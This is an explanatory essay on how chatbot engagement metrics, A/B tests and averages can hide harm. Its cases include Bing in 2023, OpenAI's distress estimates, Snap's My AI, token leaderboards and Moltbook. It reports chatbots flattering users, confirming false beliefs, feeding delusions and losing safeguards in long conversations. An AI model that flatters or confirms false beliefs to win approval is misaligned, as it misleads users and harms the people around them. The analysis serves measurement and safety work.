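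Suppose someone quarrels with their partner six times a month and takes half of the quarrels to a chatbot, which makes three visits. A new version gives honest advice. The person starts apologising, the quarrels fall to three a month, and the person trusts the chatbot enough to bring it 80% of them, so visits fall to 2.4. Another version tells the person they were right every time. The quarrels continue at six a month, and the person takes 60% of them to the chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to, so visits rise to 3.6. A team using an A/B test on return visits to choose between the two new versions would pick the flattering one, which gets 50% more visits.

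The example is invented, and it leaves out visits about other topics. A person who gets good advice about a quarrel may start asking the chatbot about work, money and cooking as well, and their total visits may go up. For a general assistant, that effect could easily be larger than the one in the example, but an app that offers only companionship gives people little else to come back for.

Users who depend on a model can visit it more often even if it doesn't flatter them. Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the pull towards it). The two normally go together, but a smoker may want the next cigarette without much enjoying it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) designed randomised trials to measure both liking and wanting over time. They found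 a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming to have lived through things. By adding more or less of this direction, they could vary how strongly the model behaved this way, as a drug trial varies the dose.

A return visit shows that a user wanted to come back, while a thumbs-up is closer to a record of whether they liked the conversation. If people keep coming back but enjoy each conversation less, retention will still look healthy. A team could check for this by following the same users over several months to see whether their ratings fall while their visits hold steady. It would have to ask for ratings at random moments, because people who no longer enjoy the conversations may also stop rating them unprompted.

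According to Sharma and colleagues' review of the research, neither these trials nor a separate set by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found any discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological and social health. This weakens the claim that people who keep returning must be getting something lasting from it. It doesn't show that they are being harmed, and people are entitled to do many enjoyable things that don't improve their health.

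### The case for trusting users

OpenAI treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, which is a reasonable default. Most people use chatbots for ordinary tasks, and someone who keeps getting bad help with those will eventually go elsewhere. Adults also know much about their own lives that a company doesn't. Many want a warm chatbot, as the protests at GPT-4o's withdrawal showed, and it is paternalistic for a company to override that preference for their own good.

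This argument is stronger because harm is hard to define. One of Sharma and colleagues' test prompts describes a person who has a report due at five o'clock, hasn't eaten by one, and asks the AI to decide what to do. One answer tells the person to stop and eat at once, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the person by asking which option sounds more doable. The grader classed the first answer as disempowering, but the preference model scored it much higher (0.838 against −0.139). Many people would also prefer the first answer. Someone too tired to think has good reason to ask for a decision, and Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

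But the case is much weaker for flattery, because people can't make an informed choice about something they have misunderstood. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so giving them one would respect what they wanted better than giving them more of the flattery they rated highly.

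Flattery can also harm people who never agreed to it. If a chatbot's flattery persuades someone not to apologise, the other person in the quarrel suffers too. The objection to paternalism covers only risks that people take for themselves, so it doesn't apply here.

A company can give users the warmth they ask for and still tell them when they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and flattery separately in one experiment. Flattery made people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, whether or not the tone was friendly and human-like. The tone itself had no significant effect on either.

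### Asking again later

A company can respect people's judgement without relying on their first reaction by asking them again after some weeks. If they still think the advice was good after living with the results, the company has a much better reason to believe them.

The Claude ratings contain a rough version of this test. In some conversations, the user appeared to have already acted on what Claude said. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly". Thumbs-up rates were substantially below the baseline in these conversations, but above it in conversations that only had the potential for this kind of harm. The difference is partly due to the method, because the grader often identified users who had acted by their expressions of regret, and wouldn't have counted someone who was glad they sent the message. The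 ratings are therefore evidence that approval can turn into regret, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Distorted beliefs didn't follow this pattern. People who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by confronting a supposed conspirator or ending a relationship, still rated their conversations above the baseline. They might give the same rating a month later, because they would still hold the belief. The table shows the probable result for each measure.

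| What the chatbot did | Rating on the day | Return visits | The user's view weeks later | An informed outsider's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave good advice | Usually good | Up or down | Good | Good |
| Gave flattering advice that the user comes to regret | Good | Up at first | Poor | Poor |
| Confirmed a false belief that the user keeps | Good | Up | Good | Poor |

A delayed survey would detect advice that people came to regret, which both of the usual counts miss. A company could run one in an A/B test by asking a random sample from each group, four weeks after the advice, whether it had turned out well. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% satisfied would take about 1,100 answers per group. If one person in ten replies, the company would need to ask about 11,000 people per group, which is easy for a product with millions of users. The sample has to include people who have since stopped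 using the product. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey no longer used any chatbots.

Someone other than the user has to judge answers that involve the user's false beliefs. Clinicians could review a sample of conversations in which a user describes being watched or chosen for a mission, if the users had agreed or the company had removed identifying details. The reviewers would need to see whole conversations, because Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs usually grew over many exchanges as the user built on each confirmation. A single reply from the middle might look like ordinary encouragement.

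## When averages hide rare and severe harm

Conversations that feed a delusion are rare, so they barely affect a figure averaged over all users. Suppose a company measures satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. An update raises it by one point for 99% of users, lowers it by 50 points for 0.1% and makes no difference to the rest. The average changes by

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 50 = 0.94.$$

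The harm takes only 0.05 points off the gain. If the product has 800 million users, the 0.1% are 800,000 people.

Even a much worse harm would barely lower the average, because a harm that affects a share $f$ of users can lower it by at most $f$ times the length of the scale. Here that maximum is 0.1 points. Each harmed person would have to lose 990 points on a 100-point scale to cancel everyone else's gain. The median would barely move either.

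Usage counts can be even more misleading, because harmed users may add to them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from the logs of 19 people who had been drawn into delusional conversations with chatbots, or roughly 20,600 messages per person. If half of these were the chatbot's replies, each person sent about 10,300 on average. At the average ChatGPT user's mid-2025 rate of 25 messages a week, sending that many would take nearly eight years. The 19 people were in the study because something had gone wrong, so the logs don't show how many heavy users are harmed.

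### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023. In its first-week post, Microsoft reported the 71% thumbs-up rate and increased engagement, and said people were using chat for "social entertainment", a market it hadn't fully foreseen. It thanked testers for exploring the service's limits and cheerfully mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions".

The same post traced Bing's bad replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. Someone who asks a question every two minutes reaches 15 in half an hour. The two-hour sessions were therefore among the most likely to have gone wrong.

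Microsoft's two explanations were that a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, quotes a fuller account from Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive. If users wrote rude or strange things for several turns, the model could lose track of who had said what and start predicting the user's next line instead of replying.

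Microsoft told testers that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it". That was probably true, but the rarity of the problem is a poor measure of how bad it was for those who did run into it. Around 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. It explained that the vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

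If the 50-message count includes Bing's replies, 50 messages are about 25 questions, so more than 1% of chats must have reached 15 questions. Microsoft didn't publish what share did. Suppose it was 2%, and one in ten of those chats went badly. The bad chats would then be 0.2% of all chats, and even if testers had rated every chat, the bad ones could have lowered the thumbs-up rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

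The cap also stopped people who were having long, useful chats, but it worked without anyone having to identify the bad conversations. Microsoft raised the limit to 100 turns a day within about a week, and later to 30 per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. In September 2023 Parakhin wrote, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", as Search Engine Roundtable reported. He added that he never came close himself, even when researching papers. The remark was casual, but before the first cap about one chat in a hundred had run to some 25 questions, and a group that small is easy to overlook.

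Willison also points to a complaint that a user posted in a public support thread on 23 November 2022, while Microsoft was quietly testing the chatbot in India and perhaps elsewhere. The complaint described a conversation very like the ones that caused the scandal. Willison guesses that nobody on the relevant teams saw it, because it was too bizarre for anyone to pass on.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

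In April 2025, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so its dashboard couldn't have shown how many users were in trouble. A user who was hospitalized would have appeared only as an account that had gone inactive. Through their reporting, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. That is far too few people to noticeably affect any count of weekly users.

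OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The table converts the shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
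| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people twice.

These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes some with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. To find out whether a new version makes things worse, a company has to compare these rates in an A/B test.

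The choice of denominator also matters. Psychosis or mania looks seven times rarer as a share of messages than as a share of users. At 25 messages a week, 10,000 users send 250,000 messages, and 0.01% of those is 25. Seven of the 10,000 users show signs, so each accounts for three or four of the worrying messages, and everything else they write counts as normal. A share of users is the better measure, since the harm happens to people. (The rate of severe distortion found in Claude conversations, about 1 in 1,300, uses a third denominator and isn't comparable with either.)

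All of these estimates depend on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Its recall is the share of real cases it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall.

When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false alarm rate is low. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier with 80% recall finds 560 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, that adds 999 people. The classifier then flags 0.16% of all users, more than twice the true rate, and nearly two-thirds of the people it flags are false alarms.

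A company that knows its error rates can correct for them. With recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $q$ among unaffected users,

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - q}{r - q}.$$

But if the company knows only that $q$ is between 0.05% and 0.15%, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from less than 0.01% to 0.13%. OpenAI didn't publish either error rate with its estimates, and it warned that the estimates might change materially. The 560,000 figure is best read as a sign that the number is large, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and not as a count.

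Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, which covers only people who show signs of psychosis in a particular week, but it suggests that many more people could be susceptible.

Newer rates are hard to find. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but neither it nor a more detailed post in May gave a new estimate of how many users are affected. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion in October 2026. If that is a weekly count and the 2025 rate still held, about 840,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. There is no particular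 reason to think the rate has held, since OpenAI has replaced its models and retrained them to respond differently.

### How many users a test needs

Some events should never happen, such as a chatbot giving a suicidal person instructions. If a company checks $n$ randomly chosen users and finds no such event, the true rate could still be above zero. The chance of seeing none when the rate is $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

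$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, a company needs $3/0.0007$, or about 4,300 users, without a single event to rule out a rate of 0.07%. The users have to be independent, so a thousand conversations with one person count as one observation. The calculation also assumes that the company would notice every event. If it would notice only half of them, it needs twice as many users.

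The month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users was far smaller than this. If 0.07% of such people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, there was about an even chance that no participant would do so in that week. The study was designed to measure average changes in loneliness and dependence, and it was large enough for that. Its researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The suggestion was not acted on for months, until reports emerged that some users had been badly affected.

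Signs of psychosis occur in any large population, so for these a company has to look for an increase. With rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the old and new groups, the number of users needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance that the test will detect a real change of this size. The formula assumes that the company checks the result once, at the end.

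| Change to detect | Users in each group |
|---|---|
| Doubling, from 0.07% to 0.14% | about 33,600 |
| The same doubling, with the classifier described above | about 92,000 |
| Doubling of a rarer event, from 0.007% to 0.014% | about 336,000 |
| Increase of a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084% | about 616,000 |

ChatGPT has enough users for even the last row, because 1% of 800 million users is 8 million people, but in April 2025 OpenAI lacked a way to recognise the event. If a start-up with 20,000 users puts 10,000 in each group, it should expect 7 cases in one and 14 in the other after a doubling, and the test would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

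When real cases are scarce, a company can create artificial ones. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a test of this kind for harmful content. Experts wrote templates for conversations that could go wrong, and a program followed them while posing as a user. GPT-4 then labelled the results, using guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely matched those of people. Because every conversation in such a test is risky, a few hundred can reveal problems that would be hard to spot among millions of ordinary chats.

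OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to cause failures. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, automated graders found that its October 2025 model behaved as intended 92% of the time, against 27% for the version released that August. A difference that large would be obvious from a few dozen conversations. But OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The rate of harm depends on how often dangerous situations arise as well as on how often the model handles them badly, and a test on prepared conversations measures only the second.

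### Harm that takes longer than a test

Adding users to a test won't reveal harm that starts after the test ends. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of mental health harm. Among the 64 that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, and the middle half ranged from 5 to 24 months. This suggests that few of these users came to harm in their first week, although problems could have begun much earlier than the length of use indicates, and people chose whether to respond.

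Suppose a new version would harm 0.07% of users over a year. If the cases were spread evenly, about 0.0013% of users would be harmed in any one week. Ruling out a rate that low would take more than 220,000 users, compared with 4,300 for the yearly rate. If the harm comes only from months of repeated agreement, a one-week test won't detect it however many people take part.

A short test also gives misleading reassurance about illness. Most people who fall ill during the test will have used the old version for months beforehand, and random assignment splits them about evenly between the two groups. The groups will have similar rates of illness because both rates mainly reflect what happened before the test.

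In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, two and a half years after Microsoft found a similar problem with Bing. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford University laboratory that helped test GPT-5, told the Times that the model gave much better advice than its predecessor but couldn't detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

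Some risks become visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that one conversation may contain subtle signs of harmful intent, and a later one may contain a request that looks innocent without them. A classifier that reads each conversation separately would pass both. To address this, OpenAI has a model write short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in serious cases. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

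### Splitting the results

Reporting results separately for different groups can reveal harm that an average hides. Suppose 99% of chats are short and 0.1% of those fail, while the other 1% are long and 20% of those fail. The overall failure rate is about 0.30%. An update then halves the failure rate in short chats but raises it to 22% in long ones. The overall rate falls to about 0.27%, which hides the increase in long chats unless the two groups are reported separately.

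Conversation length isn't enough by itself. The 19 people in the delusional-spirals study had conversations with a median length of 14 messages, though a few very long ones raised the mean to about 82. A team that examined only long chats would have missed the short ones, so it also needs to know each person's total use of the product.

In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The report doesn't say over what period OpenAI measured the 2%. If it is a daily figure, 2% of teenagers at three hours each would contribute 3.6 minutes to the average, about a quarter of it. Publishing the second figure was useful, because readers given only the average might conclude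 that hardly anyone uses ChatGPT heavily. Data on how those heavy users are doing would be even more useful.

OpenAI also said that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Many might have left anyway. The company could test this by withholding the reminder from a random group.

Splitting by topic is easier to justify, since risky Claude conversations were far more common in discussions of relationships than in programming. Splitting by vulnerability is the hardest to do well, because companies rarely know which users are vulnerable, and often the users don't know either. Only 32.4% of the 185 harm reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a study at a large medical centre in which 61% of the cases involved patients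 having their first episode of psychosis. A dashboard that tracked only users with a known diagnosis of psychosis would have missed most of those cases. Changes in behaviour, such as a sharp increase in use at night, may be a better guide, although they will also flag harmless use, such as students studying late before an exam.

If the new version in an A/B test encourages people to chat for longer, its long chats will include many cheerful users who would otherwise have stopped after five minutes. The share of long chats that go wrong may then fall even though the number of such chats rises. Analysts can avoid being misled by grouping people according to how they used the product before the test, which the new version can't have changed.

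### What splitting costs

Small groups give imprecise results. If heavy users are 1% of the total and suffer distress at the same rate as everyone else, detecting a doubling among them requires 33,600 heavy users in each half of the test, or 3.4 million users per half overall. Far fewer are needed if the harm is concentrated among heavy users. If all of the 0.07% of users in distress were heavy users, 7% of that group would be affected, and about 300 heavy users in each half would be enough to detect a doubling. The test would still need around 30,000 users per half to include that many heavy users, but staff would only have to review the conversations of 300 of them.

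Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% error rate in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a change that isn't real. A company can keep the overall error rate at about 5% by requiring stronger evidence from each group, but then each group needs nearly twice as many users to detect the same change. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, based on known risks, and to treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason to run another test.

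Alerts about individual people have the same difficulty, with more at stake. The charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teenage version with more than a dozen accounts and said that none produced a timely alert to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have been over by then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were ten of those, a system that sends timely alerts in more than about a quarter of such cases would be unlikely to have sent none. Ten accounts are enough for this estimate because the testers staged the dangerous conversations themselves. Measuring how often the system alarms parents for no reason would take a large sample of ordinary teenagers.

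Detecting rare and severe harm requires people or software to read conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages, and a worker who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Automated classifiers reduce how much people have to read, but they also create records of who seems suicidal or deluded, and some of those records will be wrong. OpenAI says it keeps its safety notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. A company doesn't need to know who its users are to measure a launch. It can count the flagged users in each group, have staff check a small sample with identifying details removed, and then delete the labels.

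## When growth and retention count the wrong people

Reporting results separately for different groups helps only if the same people stay in each group. The people counted in a usage figure keep changing as dissatisfied users leave and newcomers replace them. Companies also give people products they never asked for, and some accounts aren't run by people.

### Averages over the people who stayed

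Meta's breadth metric covers everyone assigned to a version, while its depth metric covers only those who used it. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 people to each of two versions of a chatbot. With the old version, 50 light users each spend one hour a week and 50 heavy users each spend ten. The new version drives away 40 of its 50 light users and changes nothing for anyone else.

| | Old version | New version |
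|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| People still active | 100 | 60 |
| Heavy users among the active | 50% | 83% |
| Total hours a week | 550 | 510 |
| Hours per active person (depth) | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Hours per person assigned | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Depth rises by 55% although nobody spends a minute longer with the chatbot, and total time falls by 7%.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this. Half of each group are heavy users at the start, but whether people stay active depends partly on which version they got. An analyst who keeps only the active people therefore undoes the randomisation, and ends up comparing a group that is 50% heavy users with one that is 83% heavy users. Running the test on a million people would make the 55% figure more precise, but it would still be misleading.

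A fair comparison would match the 60 people who stayed with the 60 people in the old group who would also have stayed if given the new version, but nobody can identify them. Their average use of the old version must be between 2.5 hours, the average for its 60 lightest users, and 8.5 hours, the average for its 60 heaviest. The new version's effect on people who stay is therefore between zero and six extra hours a week, which is too wide a range to be much use. Averaging over everyone assigned, and counting people who left as zero, shows that use fell by 0.4 hours per person.

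Depth also depends on when it is measured. The table shows a week after the 40 people had gone. If each of them had tried the new version for 12 minutes before leaving, depth in that earlier week would have been 5.18 hours, slightly worse than with the old version. It would then have jumped to 8.5 once they were no longer in the denominator. Meta adds up each person's use over a single week, so someone who tries a new model once and gives up still lowers depth. Its depth figures are therefore more trustworthy than figures from the eighth week of a long test would be.

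Breadth can mislead as well. Suppose 50 light users open the chatbot one day a week and 50 heavy users open it five days a week, an average of 3.0 days. Then 40 light users leave, and the heavy users start coming six days a week. The product has lost 40% of its users, but breadth rises to 3.1 days when averaged over all 100 people, including those who left.

The eleventh version of Meta's character model raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, according to Nie and colleagues. People probably enjoyed talking to it more, but those two numbers alone can't rule out a loss of light users. The share of assigned people who used the product at all would show whether that happened. Meta can easily calculate this share because it already uses the number of active people as the denominator of depth.

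Ratings have a similar problem within a single conversation. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, and often left earlier clarifying answers unrated. Someone who gives up halfway never reaches the point where people tend to rate. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed a lot between kinds of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a thumbs-up rate can change just because people start using the product for something else.

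### Growing intake and falling retention

New users can hide departures as long as enough people keep joining. The usual way to check is to follow a cohort, a group of people who joined at the same time, and plot the share still active against time since joining. This invented app gets twice as many new users each month as the month before.

| Month of joining | New users | Active 1 month later | Active 2 months later | Active 3 months later |
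|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| February | 2,000 | 40% | 30% | |
| March | 4,000 | 30% | | |
| April | 8,000 | | | |

Each row follows one cohort as it ages, and each column compares cohorts at the same age. The problem is in the first percentage column, where the share of users who come back after a month falls with each new cohort.

The totals look splendid. If $N_c$ people join in month $c$ and a share $r_c(k)$ of them are active $k$ months later, the number of active users in month $t$ is

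$$A_t = \sum_{c \le t} N_c \, r_c(t-c).$$

That gives 1,000 active users in January and 10,150 in April. The number of returning users also rises, from 500 in February to 2,150 in April, because the number of new users grows faster than the share who return falls.

Nearly 80% of April's active users joined that month, so the company can't yet know how many of them will return. The team therefore knows least about retention when growth is fastest. If only 2,000 people join in May and retention keeps falling at about the same rate, active users will fall by half, to about 5,200. People drawn by a scandal can produce a similar peak.

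Cumulative sign-ups would still rise in May, from 15,000 to 17,000. They are the sum of each month's intake, $N_c$, which is never negative, so the total can't fall even if every user has left. The same is true of downloads and of messages sent "since launch".

Cohort curves usually flatten with age because the people most likely to leave go first, and this is easy to mistake for growing loyalty. Suppose half of a cohort's members have a 50% chance of leaving in any month, the other half have a 10% chance, and these chances never change. Then 30% of the cohort leave in the first month, 24% of the remainder leave in the second, and 19% of those still left leave in the third. A company that surveys its two-year-old accounts will hear mostly from people who were less likely to leave from the start.

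### My AI arrives in everyone's inbox

Retention also means less when people didn't choose the product. In February 2023 Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, gave its paying subscribers a chatbot called My AI. Silverman (2023), in *Snapchat Is Joining the AI Revolution*, reported nearly 2 million messages a day from that period. On 19 April Snap began giving My AI to all users and pinned it to the top of their inboxes, according to Social Media Today. Users could block or hide any other contact (The Washington Times, 2023), but only subscribers could remove My AI, so people who didn't want it had to pay to get rid of it.

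Snap's *Early Insights on My AI* announced that more than 150 million people had sent My AI over 10 billion messages by 11 June. The company's own totals work out at about 190 million messages a day since the wider launch. Most of the hundredfold increase in daily messages probably came from Snap giving the chatbot to far more people.

Usage looks less impressive as a share of everyone who could have used My AI. Snapchat had more than 750 million monthly users, so about one in five had ever written to the chatbot, though some of the others may have received it only recently. Those who had written to it sent 67 messages each on average, and that average includes anyone who asked how to delete it.

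Later totals suggest that use then slowed. Snap's *Q3 2023 Investor Letter* (2023) reported 200 million people and 20 billion messages since launch. If those totals run to the end of September, the second 10 billion messages took about 111 days, while nearly all of the first 10 billion took 53. The published total had doubled, but the daily average had dropped to about 90 million messages, less than half the earlier rate. This is a rough estimate because both message totals are rounded. A drop is also normal after the novelty of a new feature wears off.

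Many people were angry about My AI's arrival. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by Tubefilter (2023), Snapchat's reviews in Apple's US app store averaged 1.67 out of 5 in the week after the wider launch, down from 3.05 in the first quarter. There were five times as many reviews as usual, and 75% of them gave one star, up from about 35%. Those figures imply that one-star reviews rose about elevenfold, while all other reviews together nearly doubled. However, people who write reviews are not typical users, and the surge was already fading by 25 April.

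Yet Snapchat itself kept growing. Snap (2023) reported 397 million daily users for the second quarter, 14% more than a year earlier, with increases in every region. But people open Snapchat to talk to their friends, and they may keep doing so even if they don't want My AI. The growth in daily users therefore doesn't show whether they minded the chatbot.

Snap could have reported what share of the people who wrote to My AI in their first week wrote again in their fifth. It could also have let a random group of non-subscribers remove the chatbot for free and counted how many did. Unlike the message total, either number would measure whether people wanted My AI.

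None of this shows that My AI's answers were poor. The early complaints were mostly that users couldn't remove it. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred to the Justice Department a complaint alleging risks and harms to young users, according to its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). The complaint isn't public, and two commissioners opposed the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). Snap replied that the commission "lacks concrete evidence", as Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025) reported. A link between heavy use of My AI and harm remains unproved.

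### Employees with a number to reach

People at work have even less freedom to stop using a product. If managers expect everyone to use an AI tool each week, weekly retention will be close to 100% whether the tool is excellent or useless.

In 2026, staff at several technology companies competed on how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and customers usually pay by the token. At Meta, an employee independently built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 staff and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" to the heaviest users, according to Munis (2026). Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which cites reporting by The Information. The top user's total was 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average if it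 covers the same period. Some staff left AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, running for hours to raise their totals.

Similarly, Amazon employees told reporters that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to generate unnecessary activity, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) described staff running trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon discouraged managers from judging people by their token counts, according to one person familiar with the matter, but some employees evidently thought the counts mattered anyway. Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce were also wasting tokens to meet usage targets.

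Meta and Amazon both soon dropped the tracking, Fortune (2026) later reported. Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

The leaderboards had the sensible purpose of getting people to experiment and find good uses for AI. A token count shows whether someone has tried the tools, but it is a poor measure of what they achieved, even if nobody cheats, because it measures resources used. An agent that fails twice before it succeeds uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time, so part of the total may be failure demand.

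Suppose one programmer uses 10 million tokens and produces ten changes that colleagues accept and that still work a month later. Another uses 500 million and produces twelve such changes. The second ranks higher on a token leaderboard but uses about 42 million tokens per accepted change, compared with 1 million for the first. Ranking them by that ratio, lowest first, would reverse their order. A company could also look at teams with no usage target or leaderboard, since their use is closer to voluntary.

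There is no public data comparing token use at these companies with the quality of the work. The heaviest users may include some of the best engineers as well as people running agents overnight for show. The targets inflated the counts, but it is unclear whether they made anyone's work worse.

Usage metrics can also mislead the companies that sell the models. Tokens used on a pointless task still count as usage for the supplier and, if the customer pays by the token, as revenue. A supplier that sees a large customer's use double in a month can't tell from the total whether the customer's staff have found a valuable new use for the model or are competing on a leaderboard that ranks them by usage.

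### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. Within days it had 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found an exposed Moltbook database, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reported that only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 agents each.

| What is counted | Number | Who counted |
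|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, about 31 January | 1.5 million | Moltbook |
| Registered agents, on a later version of the homepage | More than 2.8 million | Moltbook |
| Agents that had posted or commented by 6 October | 184,909 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Agents active in the busiest week | About 124,000 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Agents active in a week by early October | Fewer than about 12,400 | De Marzo and colleagues |
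| Human owners, about 31 January | About 17,000 | Wiz |

A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows the homepage total. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed the site for eight months and report the activity counts in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

Registrations were a poor guide to interest because the site didn't limit them. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, easily created more than 400,000 accounts according to Neowin, or about 500,000 according to The Daily Wire. If the headline figure of 1.5 million included all of them, his test accounted for between a quarter and a third of it. His accounts would also distort the average of 88 agents per owner, which is a poor measure of how many agents a typical owner had.

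Active agents are a better count than registered agents. The number of active agents fell by more than a factor of ten from its peak, a drop the registered total would not have shown. De Marzo and colleagues don't split active agents by joining date, but their totals still put an upper limit on retention. Even if every agent active in October had also been active in the busiest week, at most one in ten of that week's agents could still have been active. By then only a few tens of new agents were joining each day, too few to hide the departures.

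Retention is harder to interpret when the users are programs, because a person has to decide to return to a website, while an agent can keep posting until its owner switches it off. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) found one agent that had posted 10,235 times in 61 days, or about once every eight or nine minutes. The median agent had posted three times, and 28.7% had posted only once.

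Ayan also found that 62.8% of the 2.19 million posts were short pieces of code rather than conversation. The code claimed units of a digital token for the agent that posted it. On 9 February, the busiest day for posts, such posts made up 96% of the total. Much of the launch boom therefore came from agents claiming tokens, and posting later collapsed partly because they stopped.

Excluding those posts made the rest of the site look better. Only 28% of all posts received any comment, which suggests that the agents were mostly ignoring each other. Among the ordinary-language posts, 61.3% received a comment, with an average of 11.5 comments each, and the comments were more closely related to the posts than chance would explain. Moltbook's totals greatly exaggerated how much conversation there was, but they don't prove that the conversation was bad.

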